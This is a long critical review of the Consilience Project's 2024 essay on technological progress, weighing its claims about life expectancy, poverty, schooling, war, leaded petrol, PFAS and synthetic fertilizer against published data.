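# The Consilience Project's Critique of Technological Progress and Techno-Optimism

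## The essay and the view of progress it disputes

The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) is a long essay about what people mean when they say the world is getting better. It argues that the usual idea of progress counts the benefits of new technology but leaves out much of the harm it does to other people, other species and the future. According to the essay, humanity could survive this mistake while its tools were weak, but can't keep surviving it as those tools grow stronger. The essay calls for a stricter definition of progress and a more careful way of inventing things.

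### A publication without bylines

The Consilience Project is an online publication of the Civilization Research Institute, a US nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks to civilization. *About the Project* lists a team of thirteen. Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who co-founded the institute, handles strategy. Zak Stein, who works on psychology and education, and Alex Randall, formerly of the British government, share the editorial work. The team credits every article to the group, without bylines, because it wants readers to judge the content and not the personality behind it. The institute takes responsibility for the views. Schmachtenberger is the essay's public face, but outsiders cannot tell which parts are his.

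Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast The Great Simplification (2024), interviewed him about the essay in June 2024 and told listeners that he and his colleagues had just written it. The episode summary, The Great Simplification's *Moving from Naive to Authentic Progress*, calls him a co-author. The essay came out some weeks later, with a cover date of 16 July 2024. A few of its notes cite web pages last consulted on 1 or 2 July, so work on it evidently continued after the interview. A PDF, version 1.1, followed in August. Its notes are hard to check because the note numbers in the text stop at 236, while the list of notes runs to 357, and the two do not match.

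The Consilience Project seems to have published nothing more on progress since, and in August 2026 "Development in Progress" was still at the top of the list on its home page. The Civilization Research Institute returned to the subject in *Reality Check*, dated 30 January 2025, which is harsher than the earlier paper. *Reality Check* criticizes nearly every organized attempt to improve the world, from environmentalism to the United Nations, and argues that such efforts mostly fail and often leave things worse. Its short list of real successes includes the campaign against Guinea worm disease, which needed only education, water filters and hygiene, and which threatened nobody's profits.

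### Two earlier essays

The Project began during the Covid pandemic. According to a speaker for the team in Becoming Denizen's *Redefining Progress*, its first subjects were propaganda, information warfare and how facts can mislead. It took up technology soon after.

In August 2021 the Consilience Project published *The Case Against Naive Technocapitalist Optimism*. The team uses "technocapitalism" to mean the Silicon Valley belief that technology drives history, that private start-ups and their investors produce the technology, and that improvement will therefore keep coming. Believers often cite Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and extend it to society at large.

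In 2021 the team's objections were mostly about money, specifically who owned and steered innovation. It argued that owners of capital and patents take the largest share of the gains, and put the richest 1% of people in control of about 46% of the world's wealth. Private funders also steer research towards whatever will sell soon, and they may bias the findings. In one analysis the team cited, privately funded research was four times as likely as publicly funded research to reach a favourable conclusion about a drug. Yet the team hardly disputed that innovation had made people materially better off, and granted in the same essay that technology has brought near-universal rises in living standards to industrialized countries. It proposed a modest remedy of some public direction and perhaps a mixture of public and private funding, and listed the drawbacks of that as well.

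The Consilience Project's *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (June 2022) argues that a tool changes what its users care about, whatever its designers intended. A bathroom scale gives people a number for their weight every morning, and they come to value that number more than it is worth as a sign of health. The plough favoured upper-body strength and so raised the standing of men. It also made it hard for people to worship an animal they had to beat all day. The paper calls such effects "psychosocial externalities" and sorts designers by their attitude to them. Naive designers assume that technology is good, luddite designers that it is bad, and nihilistic designers that it is neutral and its effects depend on the user. The paper recommends a fourth attitude, "axiological" design, in which designers take responsibility for the values their tools will foster.

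Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that philosophers of technology now widely reject the neutral view, but adds that it remains unclear whether talk of values in technology is a figure of speech or a factual claim. The 2022 essay offers little evidence on that point. It cites a correlation between the availability of bathroom scales and cases of anorexia, but gives only a plausible story about the plough.

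In 2024 the team kept both complaints and also questioned the word "progress" itself. It now challenged the usual statistics on life expectancy, poverty, schooling and violence, and so made its 2021 concession about living standards much more grudgingly. It examined one invention, synthetic fertilizer, at length. It also proposed a test for progress and described methods for meeting it, such as "yellow teaming", which means examining a planned technology for the harm it could do elsewhere even if it works as intended.

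### The progress narrative

The Consilience Project calls the belief that technology, markets and science improve human life overall the "progress narrative". It names three leading proponents: Hans Rosling, a Swedish physician who wrote *Factfulness* (2018) with his son and daughter-in-law; Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and the author of *Enlightenment Now* (2018); and Carl Sagan, an astronomer who defended science as "a candle in the dark" in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1996).

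The optimists' case is strong. Knowledge accumulates, so nobody born today has to rediscover calculus. People have used that knowledge to build tools that keep them warm, dull their pain and cure their diseases. Trade gives strangers a reason to keep one another alive. Pinker remarked, in a line the Consilience Project quoted in 2021, that people do not kill their customers or their lenders. The historical record shows longer lives, less extreme poverty, wider literacy and fewer deaths in war. Rosling's main complaint was that most people do not know this record and imagine a world much worse than the real one. Inventors make mistakes, some terrible, but a society that keeps learning can correct them, so the long-term trend is upward.

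The team tells this story with some sympathy, calling it ennobling and praising the gratitude it encourages towards earlier generations. It then suggests that people believe the story because it is comforting, and that we can learn more from their motives than from their arguments. This is a poor objection, since a comforting belief may well be true.

The essay is also a little unfair to the three men. Rosling refused to be called an optimist and described himself as a "possibilist". Pinker gave a chapter to the environment and another to existential threats. Sagan spent years warning governments about nuclear winter. None of them thought technology was harmless. The disagreement is narrower than the essay's tone suggests. It is about whether people can rely on later inventions to fix the harm caused by earlier ones, or must deal with that harm before an invention is released.

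### Advance and progress

The team's answer depends on the economic concept of an externality, a harm or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than those who chose it. For example, a factory owner who dumps waste into a river saves money but pollutes the water for people downstream. Internalizing the externality means making those who cause the harm prevent it, repair it or pay for it. Economists tend to favor putting a price on the harm, such as a tax on the waste, so that the owner counts the damage among the factory's costs. The team also wants inventors to foresee side effects and plan to resolve them in advance.

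The essay also stretches the term "negative externality." One of its clearest examples is Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart disease. But Vioxx harmed the customers who took it, so an economist would more likely speak of a defective product or of missing information. The difference matters in practice because customers can at least sue the manufacturer, which fish and people not yet born cannot do.

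The Consilience Project distinguishes advances from progress. An advance is a technical improvement, such as a more efficient or powerful tool. Progress is a change that still looks good after someone has taken all its effects into account, including externalities. Hypersonic missiles with nuclear warheads are an astonishing engineering advance, but they are not progress because they don't make families within range better off. When people count an advance as an improvement and leave out its side effects, the team calls the result immature progress, or sometimes naive or fake progress.

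The term "immature" comes from developmental psychology. A small child cannot see past its own wants, and the team thinks a civilization that ignores the harm it does elsewhere is in the same condition. The metaphor also introduces a weaker claim, that inventors mostly act on immature desires such as money, status, reckless curiosity or the wish to impress their parents. The argument about externalities does not depend on this claim, since leaded petrol poisoned children regardless of its inventor's motives.

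### The test and what it leaves undecided

The Consilience Project writes that a change equals progress only if its externalities are systematically identified and internalized "as far as reasonably possible". People have to do this, so whether a change qualifies depends a good deal on who they are and what standard they use.

The team mixes a rule about conduct with a rule about results. Inventors pass the test in the sentence just given if they look hard for harm and deal with what they find. But the team also wants innovation to be "net-neutral to net-positive" for everything it touches, now and in the future. An innovation can meet one rule and fail the other. A scrupulous company may release a drug that injures people even though all the evidence it could have had suggested the drug was safe. Surgeons took up ether in the 1840s without any systematic study of its side effects, so anaesthesia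 was not progress by the conduct rule when it arrived, although the team itself treats it as an obvious good.

The rule about results also has a gap. Suppose that a change affects *n* parties, and that party *i* gains an amount *g*ᵢ, which is negative if the party loses. "Net-neutral to net-positive" could mean that no *g*ᵢ may be negative. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement if at least one party gains, and hardly any invention qualifies. Even the electric lamp hurt candle makers. Or the phrase could mean that the weighted sum *w*₁*g*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ may not be negative, where each weight *w*ᵢ sets how much that party's interests count. The team probably means the sum, since it accepts that difficult trade-offs will remain and asks people to balance the interests of all stakeholders. But it supplies no weights. It also argues that the things people value most, such as health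 and meaning, are hard to measure, and it warns against substituting countable proxies, such as GDP for well-being, so on its own view somebody has to estimate the total by judgment.

The essay's measure of progress includes the interests of all life, present and future, which is generous but settles very little. The essay does not say how much suffering among hens outweighs a cheaper meal. It credits synthetic fertilizer with the existence of billions of people and spends pages listing the harms, but never weighs one against the other. The result can depend heavily on who does the weighing, as a later document from the Civilization Research Institute illustrates. It lists hormonal birth control among "net harmful" solutions and includes a higher divorce rate and "the erosion of male virtue" among the harms, though many people would count the freedom to leave a marriage as a benefit.

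In most cases, the builder judges the product by working through a set of questions, but the builder also wants to sell it. For the most dangerous technologies, including AI and synthetic biology, the team wants regulators to decide before release, with the burden of proof on safety. Yet the essay also describes at length how companies capture their regulators and how the law lags behind invention. The team recognizes this problem and calls for new regulatory powers with strong checks against corruption, but it does not explain how a captured state would create them.

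The word "reasonably" is still necessary, because no invention would ever pass if inventors had to foresee everything. The Consilience Project cites the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book: the effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change. Similarly vague wording has worked elsewhere. Under British safety law, employers must do what is "reasonably practicable", and in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) the Court of Appeal held that an employer may skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. The Consilience Project offers no such rule. It does not need one for the worst cases, which the team says have happened many times, because a manufacturer that knew of the harm and hid the evidence fails on any reading of "reasonably". The word is harder to apply when everybody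 acted in good faith.

### What the essay concedes

The Consilience Project expects any successful human future to involve advanced technology, and it does not want to go back to a less technological past. It says that few people would give up central heating in the middle of winter, that fewer would choose major surgery without an anaesthetic, and that no one wants smallpox to return.

Its reason concerns power more than comfort. Technology helps those who adopt it win in markets and in war, so groups that choose a low-tech life are unlikely ever to become a majority. Their withdrawal also does little about overfishing, weapons manufacture or AI development. The Consilience Project had already written in 2022 that people who opt out of new technologies lose power. The 2024 essay adds that foreseeing and containing technological risks will itself require advanced tools.

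This is sensible, but it creates a problem for the team's own proposal. If a community that gives up tractors loses ground to one that keeps them, then a company that spends money on preventing side effects should lose ground to one that does not. The Consilience Project accepts that competitors who ignore their externalities beat those who pay for them, and that real progress is not possible alongside the fake kind. But it addresses most of its methods to individual inventors and entrepreneurs. By the team's reasoning, a conscientious inventor who applies the test alone will probably go out of business, and somebody less careful will bring the product to market anyway.

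## What the usual measures of progress show and omit

Optimists who claim that life has improved rely mainly on figures for lifespan, poverty, literacy and deaths in war. The Consilience Project disputes all four. It also has a general theory of why such figures are misleading, and the theory is better than most of the examples.

### Measuring parts and missing wholes

The theory starts from the limits of science. Scientists work with what they can observe from outside and measure repeatedly, which leaves out what an experience is like for the person having it and what passes between people who love each other. The Consilience Project gives the example of a meditator wearing an EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. The trace may change in the same way every time the person meditates, but a scientist could study it for years without learning what inner stillness feels like.

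The team also objects to reductionism, the practice of explaining a whole through its parts. A cell can extract energy from food, though none of its components can do so alone. Health, on this view, likewise belongs to the whole person. No number of blood pressure, temperature and blood count readings can describe it completely, so medicine concentrates on disease, which is easier to find. Economists take reductionism further when they use GDP to represent the condition of a society. Schools do the same with test scores, and doctors with body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height and can be the same for a muscular sprinter and someone with much more body fat.

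Officials pursue a number once they have it, and a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Economists call this Goodhart's law. GDP rises when a factory sells its goods, and rises again when the town downstream pays someone to clean the factory's pollution out of the river.

The warning is sound, but it doesn't make the optimists' numbers wrong. GDP is a proxy for well-being, whereas counts of child deaths measure a harm directly. The team also uses proxies freely when they show decline, including happiness scores, reading tests and the IQ points that children lose to lead. It argues that nobody can quantify health, yet it also writes that the quality of life of the young has "demonstrably declined", which would be hard to demonstrate without measuring something.

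### Longer lives

Global life expectancy at birth rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 today. The Consilience Project accepts this rise but points out that much of it comes from fewer infant deaths, so the older averages can be misread as meaning that adults typically died in their thirties.

Average life expectancy can rise without adults living any longer. Suppose half of all children die at the age of two and everyone else dies at sixty, so the average life lasts 31 years. If only one child in twenty-five dies at two and everyone else still dies at sixty, the average rises to almost 58.

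This explains the gain but is hardly an objection to it. According to Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty in brief*, half of all children died in pre-modern times, everywhere in the world. Most parents would rank the end of that among the most important improvements. Adults gained too. Max Roser, the economist who founded Our World in Data, notes that a five-year-old in England and Wales could expect to live to 55 in 1841 and can expect to live to about 82 now.

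The team more usefully asks whether the added years are good ones. It sees little evidence that they are, but the World Health Organization's estimates of healthy life expectancy provide some. These estimates deduct time spent ill from life expectancy, with a larger deduction for worse illness. Between 2000 and 2019, the world's life expectancy rose by a little over six years and its healthy life expectancy by a little over five, before Covid reversed part of both gains. Most of the added time was therefore healthy, though it included about a year of illness, as the team suspects.

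The essay then reports year-on-year falls in US life expectancy since 2014 and blames chronic disease, overdoses, gun homicide, suicide and road accidents. The Consilience Project cites a Johns Hopkins University web page from December 2022, close to the low point in life expectancy. The essay's list of causes omits Covid, which caused most of the decline. By federal figures, American life expectancy fell from 78.9 years in 2014 to 78.6 in 2017, recovered to 78.8 in 2019, and then fell to 76.4 in 2021. It was already rising again when the essay came out, and in 2024 it reached a record 79.0. The essay could correctly have said that Americans die years earlier than people in other rich countries, but it instead described a downward trend that has since reversed.

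Another claim, taken from a December 2019 health column by Jane Brody in *The New York Times*, is that the average American over sixty takes fifteen prescription medications a year. The number is believable only as a count of prescriptions filled, including refills. Someone who takes four medicines and collects each one every three months fills sixteen prescriptions a year. In a federal survey, only about a third of Americans aged 60 to 79 had used five or more prescription drugs in the past month, which is worrying but far from an average of fifteen.

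The essay makes a stronger case about young people. Suicide among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by about 60% between 2007 and 2021, and average lifespan figures would not have revealed this. But here too the team uses an American statistic to answer a global one. The World Health Organization estimates that the global suicide rate fell by more than a third between 2000 and 2019.

### Poverty by number and by share

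Optimists cite the fall in extreme poverty, from about 60% of the world's people in 1950 to about 10% today, according to *Extreme Poverty*, a World Bank history (Mahler, 2026). The Bank now counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. Surveys do not reach back to 1950, so the early figures depend on strong assumptions about how economic growth reached the poor. The period since 1990 is better documented, and the World Bank's *Poverty* page reports that the number of extremely poor people fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026.

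The team replies that about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. Its source is Michail Moatsos, an economic historian at Utrecht University. In *Global absolute poverty* (2021), which the OECD published as *Global extreme poverty*, he estimated how many people could not afford a bare minimum of a tiny living space, some heating, and the food needed to avoid malnutrition. He found 757 million in 1820, when his series begins, and 764 million in 2018.

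In 1820, 757 million people lived in extreme poverty, about three-quarters of a world population of roughly one billion. In 2018, 764 million did, a tenth of 7.7 billion. The share fell because the population grew more than sevenfold while the number of poor people barely changed. The number of people above the poverty line rose from about 250 million to almost 7 billion. Most of the fall in the share is recent. By Moatsos's estimates, more than half of humanity was extremely poor until the mid-1950s. The rate took until 2001 to halve, and then halved again in thirteen years.

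The number of people in misery and their share of the population both matter, because the number measures how much misery there is and the share indicates a newborn's chances of escaping it. The Consilience Project printed only the number. It should have printed both, since it accuses others of taking a narrow view.

The same thing happens with its claim that there has been "almost no reduction in poverty" in thirty years, measured at $6.85 a day. The only support in the notes appears to be a 2023 tweet by Jostein Hauge, a development economist, who called the World Bank's old line of $2.15 "appallingly low" and wanted something nearer $10. The claim is about right for the number of people in poverty. The World Bank's *A higher standard of poverty in a changing world* puts 3.7 billion people below $6.85 in 1990 and 3.5 billion in 2024. But the world's population grew by 2.8 billion in those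 years. The share of people below the line fell from about two-thirds to 44%, and some three billion more people now live above it.

The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised the poverty line from $6.85 to $8.30 a day, partly because prices had changed and partly because standards in middle-income countries rise as they grow richer. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds 3.7 billion people below the new line, the same number as in 1990, though their share of the world's population fell from about 70% to about 45%.

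The team also complains that the Bank sets its bar for extreme poverty very low, which the Bank does by design. The $3 line comes from the median national poverty line among 23 low-income countries, which was Burkina Faso's. When the Bank raised the line from $2.15 and adopted new price and survey data, its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose by 125 million, but the world had not become poorer, as Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains. The revision also made past progress look faster. It raised the estimated poverty rate by 6 percentage points for 1990 but by only 1.5 for 2022, so the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty between those years rose from 1.3 to 1.5 billion.

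A more demanding poverty standard can still help the team's case, with far better evidence than a tweet. Moatsos (2022) repeated his analysis using the cost of a healthy diet and found 2.4 billion poor people in 2018, about 31% of the world. As in the other estimates, over the long run he covers, the share of people who were poor had fallen by a factor of about 2.4 while the number had more than tripled.

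Events since the essay have given more support to its pessimism. The team wrote that extreme poverty was rising in some parts of the world. Among large regions, this was true only of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, which the World Bank (2026) treats as one region. But Mahler reports that more than half of the extremely poor now live in countries where extreme poverty has risen over the past ten years. Mahler calculates that the global rate will rise from 10% to about 15% by 2050 if countries stay on their present paths. The rate has not changed since 2019. The World Bank estimates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if poverty had kept falling as fast as it did from 2000 to 2013.

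That means the decline in extreme poverty isn't inevitable. But it doesn't fit the team's view that growth itself does the harm. The large fall came from growth in East and South Asia, and people have mostly stayed poor where growth never started or didn't last. Of the 43 countries not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10% by 2050, Mahler finds that 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or corruption.

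### Were people poor before industry?

The Consilience Project also doubts the optimists' starting point. It argues that they assume nearly everyone before the nineteenth century was hungry and destitute, and that they measure in dollars what people once got from their own fields, common land and foraging. Its argument follows that of Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist who has argued with Roser and Pinker about this for years.

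Hickel's *Extreme poverty isn't natural, it's created* criticizes an older Our World in Data graph that estimated nineteenth-century poverty from GDP. That method puts about 40% of Americans in extreme poverty in 1820. The economic historian Robert Allen instead looked at what people consumed in the United States, Britain and India, and put the American figure close to zero. A 2023 paper by Hickel and Dylan Sullivan, which the essay cites, uses wages, heights and death rates to argue that extreme poverty was uncommon until colonial rule and capitalism spread it.

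Pinker called this picture of the past a "romantic fairy tale". He also said the choice of poverty line doesn't matter, because the whole distribution of incomes has moved up and the share of poor people falls wherever the line is drawn. The Bank's figures since 1990 support this claim for the share of poor people, but not for their number. Roser and his colleague Joe Hasell replied that the historical estimates try to include the value of food that families grew for themselves, so the complaint about dollars is at least partly mistaken. Our World in Data has since adopted Moatsos's estimates, which still put three-quarters of the world in extreme poverty in 1820.

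Both sides rely on the historian Moatsos, who has also written with Hickel and Sullivan. The three warn in ZNetwork's *New data on global poverty* that most countries have no household surveys from before about 1980, and that earlier estimates depend on historical GDP. Where surveys exist, the three find much less progress than the Bank does. The share of people who could not afford basic needs fell by less than 6 percentage points between 1980 and 2011, to about 17%, while their number rose from 1.01 billion to 1.20 billion. Poverty increased during the 1990s, when lenders were pressing poor countries to cut budgets and open markets.

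Hickel, Sullivan and Moatsos, in *Has extreme poverty really plunged since the 1980s?*, object that the World Bank adjusts incomes for the general level of prices in a country and not for the cost of necessities. Suppose bread costs as much in some country as in the United States, but haircuts and rents are so cheap that prices overall are half the American level. The Bank would treat $1.50 in cash there as worth $3. A family that spends nearly everything on bread could buy only about half as much with that $1.50 as it could with $3 in the United States.

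This seems a serious objection to the Bank's curve for the 1980s and 1990s. The argument about 1820 and earlier is much harder to settle, because there is little evidence for any position. Even the terrible death rate among children doesn't prove that most families were destitute, since kings lost children too. The essay is also inconsistent, because it uses Moatsos's figure of 757 million for the early nineteenth century to show that the number of poor people has not fallen, then in the next paragraph rejects the assumption that most people in those days were poor. If they were not, the figure is too high and the comparison fails.

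### Schooling

The share of adults who can read has risen from about one in eight in 1820 to about seven in eight now. The team accepts this but argues that schools teach less well than they used to. For rich countries, it cites PISA, the OECD's test of fifteen-year-olds. The average mathematics score in OECD countries fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, which the OECD equates with three-quarters of a year of learning. School closures during the pandemic must explain some of that drop, but reading and science scores in many countries were already falling before the pandemic.

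For poorer countries, the team cites a 2022 working paper from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. The paper examines what proportion of people who had completed five years of school could read. Across much of the developing world, that proportion had stagnated or fallen over several decades. Enrolment figures do not show this.

Literacy can rise sharply even as schools get worse. In a village of 100 children, for example, 20 might attend school and 16 of them learn to read. If 90 later attend and only 54 learn, the school's success rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, but more than three times as many children have learned to read.

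The essay is less careful about the past. It describes the decline of aristocratic tutoring and of the craft guilds as losses, relying for the first on a Substack essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Aristocrats' sons may well have had better teachers than any child has today, but ploughmen's daughters had none, so the essay is comparing the best education of the past with the average education of the present.

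The team also says that education used to teach children how to get along with one another, with elders passing on what they knew about living, and that modern schools have pushed this aside in favour of content. This may be true, and PISA would not detect the loss. But a lack of measurement does not show that this kind of education has declined, and the team offers little evidence beyond a general sense that it has.

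### War and the means of war

On violence, optimists mainly argue that great powers have not fought one another directly since the mid-twentieth century and that wars now kill a much smaller share of humanity. The Consilience Project replies that the two worst spikes in violence on record are recent, that the number of conflicts has been rising for two decades, and that deaths in armed conflict doubled in 2022.

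Deaths from organized violence did roughly double, from about 120,000 in 2021 to about 237,000 in 2022, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group. The essay attributes the jump largely to the war in Ukraine, but Uppsala counted more battle deaths that year in the Ethiopian war, which got far less attention in the West. The number of conflicts has also kept rising. In 2024 Uppsala recorded 61 involving at least one state, the most in records going back to 1946. The 2022 toll comes to about 3 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, and the rate at the height of the Second World War was many times higher.

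The team is right to be cautious about whether the long peace between great powers is a trend or a run of luck. Very large wars are rare, so a few decades without one prove little. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, calculated in 2018 that the peace would have to last at least another century before anyone could statistically distinguish it from chance.

The Consilience Project is much less cautious about weapons. It states that the total destructive energy available for war is "trillions-fold greater" than ever before, but in the supporting note it compares only single weapons. These are a Civil War musket, at about 1,000 joules, a hand grenade, at about 2 million, and the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear device ever tested, at 240 million billion. The note also miscalculates the difference between the bomb and the grenade as nine orders of magnitude. The bomb released about 120 billion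 times as much energy, a difference of eleven orders of magnitude.

Comparing totals gives a much smaller ratio. The Allies dropped roughly 3.4 million tons of bombs in the Second World War. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads. If they averaged 200 kilotons each, they would hold the equivalent of 2.4 billion tons of TNT, some 700 times as much. That is frightening enough without the team's claim of trillions. The number of warheads was even higher in the mid-1980s, at about 70,000.

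### Who is cherry-picking?

The Consilience Project calls cherry-picking "a fundamental feature of the progress narrative". It says that optimists collect studies that agree with them and do not mention the others. The project gets much of its own contrary evidence from Our World in Data, so this is a strange charge to bring against that site, though it may be fair to a politician who shows a single graph. The project's notes cite the site for deaths in war, the number of conflicts, obesity, hunger and air pollution. The site's chart *Number of people living in extreme poverty by region*, drawn from Moatsos, even shows the head count that the project uses against the optimists.

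The essay's own choice of evidence is harder to defend, because it leaves some of the relevant context to its notes. The main text describes old people in care homes, often depressed and alone, as a product of modern life. In a note, The Consilience Project concedes that studies of loneliness and depression among the elderly over recent decades are inconsistent and show little change. It then relies instead on a history of people living alone that starts before industrialization, but many people who live alone are not lonely.

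The text also suggests that people in developed countries are in some important ways less happy than people in developing ones, though a note says that most data show richer nations to be "slightly" happier on average and mentions criticisms of the method. The gap is often larger than that. In the *World Happiness Report 2024*, which the team cites elsewhere, Americans rated their lives 6.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and Indians 4.1.

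The team warns that its counter-examples are "not the end of the story" and says it only wants to show that every statistic has another side. That would excuse a one-sided list of true facts, but not countering a world figure with an American one, or a share with a count, without telling the reader. By the standard the team sets for the optimists, its essay cherry-picks, probably more than Roser does.

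## How inventions pass their costs to others

The Consilience Project's case depends more on its account of how well-meant inventions do harm than on statistics. An inventor sets a narrow goal and achieves it. The harm appears years later, in another country, or in people who never bought the product, so it is hard to trace to its cause. By the time somebody does, whole industries rely on the product, and giving it up would hurt people too.

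The Collingridge dilemma applies here too, since people learn about an invention's harms only once it has become expensive to change. The Consilience Project adds that because harms are hard to predict, a manufacturer that knew about one all along can later claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the rattle that occurs when fuel in a cylinder explodes at the wrong moment. This let engines get more power out of each gallon. But the lead came out in the exhaust, and lead damages children's brains. In 1979 alone American cars emitted more than 200 million pounds of it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021.

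The slow phase-out of leaded gasoline fits Collingridge's account well, but its introduction does not, because the danger was foreseeable. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison. Midgley took leave in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning, and workers at the plants that made the additive soon began to die of it. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the industrial disease expert Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. The Surgeon General's committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, and the industry then funded most of it.

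Experts had foreseen the harm from lead, but nobody with the power to stop the product had to act on their warning, so better foresight would have changed little. The team presents lead as a case of naivety, but it better illustrates its other complaint, that companies play down what they know.

The team's figures for the damage need correcting. It says that humanity had lost nearly a billion IQ points to lead from petrol by 2015. The apparent source, a 2022 paper by Michael McFarland and colleagues, found a loss of 824 million points, but only among Americans alive in 2015. For 2019 the team reports another 785 million points lost among young children worldwide, but the correct number is 765 million, according to Healio (2023).

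The death toll is much less certain. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), in *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*, estimated that lead killed 5.5 million adults in 2019 through heart and artery disease. The Global Burden of Disease study, a standard reference, had estimated 0.85 million (range 0.52 to 1.21 million), according to *Chronic lead exposure and burden of cardiovascular disease during 1990–2019*. According to WYSO (2023), the estimates differ because the lower one includes only deaths from high blood pressure, while Larsen and Sánchez-Triana also counted other effects, such as hardening of the arteries, using a model built on American data.

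In that model, the average blood lead level in poorer countries raises the risk of death from cardiovascular disease by about 50%, though the Center for Global Development gives a confidence interval from 10% to 90%. MDedge notes that many countries have no blood lead measurements. The lower estimate has since risen, and *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* describes the newest figures in that series as substantially higher than earlier ones.

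The team gives only the higher estimate, 5.5 million deaths a year. It also calls lead the leading cause of cardiovascular death, although high blood pressure kills more people even on that estimate. Because the figure directly follows the story of Midgley's additive, readers will take these as deaths from leaded petrol. Some may be, since older adults carry lead in their bones from the years when petrol contained it. But Attina and Trasande (2013) observed in *Economic Costs of Childhood Lead Exposure in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* that children's blood lead fell worldwide after countries removed lead from petrol. People now get lead from paint, old batteries, cookware and spices. The team then refers to "hundreds of millions of deaths," but even 200 million would take 36 years at the higher rate and about 235 years at the lower one.

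### Harm without a traceable cause

Most synthetic chemicals are harder to study than lead, which doctors can measure in blood. The Consilience Project makes a good argument about their combined risk. Regulators usually set a safe limit for one substance at a time, but people absorb many at once. Suppose a hundred chemicals, each at its legal limit, each add a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer. If the risks simply add up, the total is 1 in 1,000, even though no chemical exceeds its limit. The chemicals might also strengthen or weaken one another's effects. Since nearly everyone has absorbed some of them, researchers have no unexposed group for comparison.

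The team then weakens the argument by overstating how many synthetic chemicals pollute the biosphere. It writes that there are more than 279 million known chemical substances, and later describes the biosphere as poisoned by "hundreds of millions of novel synthetic chemicals." The 279 million are entries in the registry of CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, and include natural compounds and substances that a chemist made once for a paper. In 2020 Zhanyun Wang and colleagues searched national inventories and found about 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use, roughly an eighth of one percent of the CAS total. Even this smaller number is alarming, because regulators have not properly tested most of them.

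The numbers for PFAS are worse. These "forever chemicals", used in waterproof fabrics, non-stick pans and firefighting foam, hardly break down in nature. The team says that removing one small subclass of them from the environment would cost seven thousand times the world's annual GDP. Its source is *Estimated scale of costs to remove PFAS from the environment* (2024), by the engineer Alison Ling, which estimates the yearly cost of removing PFAS as fast as people add them, just enough to keep the total from growing. In slides from June 2024, Ling (2024) put that cost at $1 trillion to $600 trillion for the subclass. World GDP is about $106 trillion, so the top of the range is less than six times GDP. Even Ling's highest figure for all PFAS is about 940 times GDP.

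Ling's later work supports the team far better than the misquotation does. Ling, Aubert and colleagues (2026), in *PFAS remediation across Europe*, estimated clean-up costs for the European Union. NGI, a Norwegian research institute, puts the bill at €1.1 billion to €6 billion a year if emissions had already stopped. If emissions continue, it rises to between €52 billion and €200 billion. Even the most expensive programme would deal with less than 2% of what industry currently emits, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *€200bn-a-year PFAS clean-up effort could only address less than 2% of emissions*, so a later invention cannot easily fix the problem.

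### Bread from air

The team's main example is synthetic fertilizer. Plants need nitrogen but cannot use the form that makes up most of the air. In 1909 Fritz Haber found a way to combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertilizer, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had made the process work in a factory. Manufacturers now get most of the hydrogen from natural gas.

The team says plainly that without the Haber-Bosch process, almost two-fifths of the people now alive, more than three billion, would not exist. Its source is the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who wrote in *Detonator of the population explosion* (1999) that nearly half the world would go hungry without ammonia.

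The paper then lists 33 harms in three groups. Harms to health include crops with fewer minerals, heavy metals in soil, and obesity. In the biosphere, fertilizer washes off fields into rivers and feeds algae, which use up the oxygen and leave dead zones in the sea. Harms to society include the loss of traditional farming knowledge, the sale of small farms to large ones, and dependence on natural gas.

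The team admits that the causal links vary in strength, and they vary enormously. Runoff, nitrate in drinking water, ammonia in the air and nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, all come directly from fertilizer. Making and using nitrogen fertilizer causes about 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. But the team also blames Haber-Bosch for bad teeth from eating too much grain, a problem as old as farming, and for plastic particles from greenhouses. It includes genetically modified crops because fertilizer "set a precedent" for technical solutions, and cattle ranching in the Amazon because more people want more beef. The reasoning about beef would also blame the smallpox vaccine for deforestation, since the vaccine increased the population too.

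One entry wrongly states that population growth has raised resource use per person more than a hundredfold. The supporting note documents population growth but gives no figure for resource use per person, which population growth would not by itself raise. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues calculated that the world's use of materials per person roughly doubled during the twentieth century.

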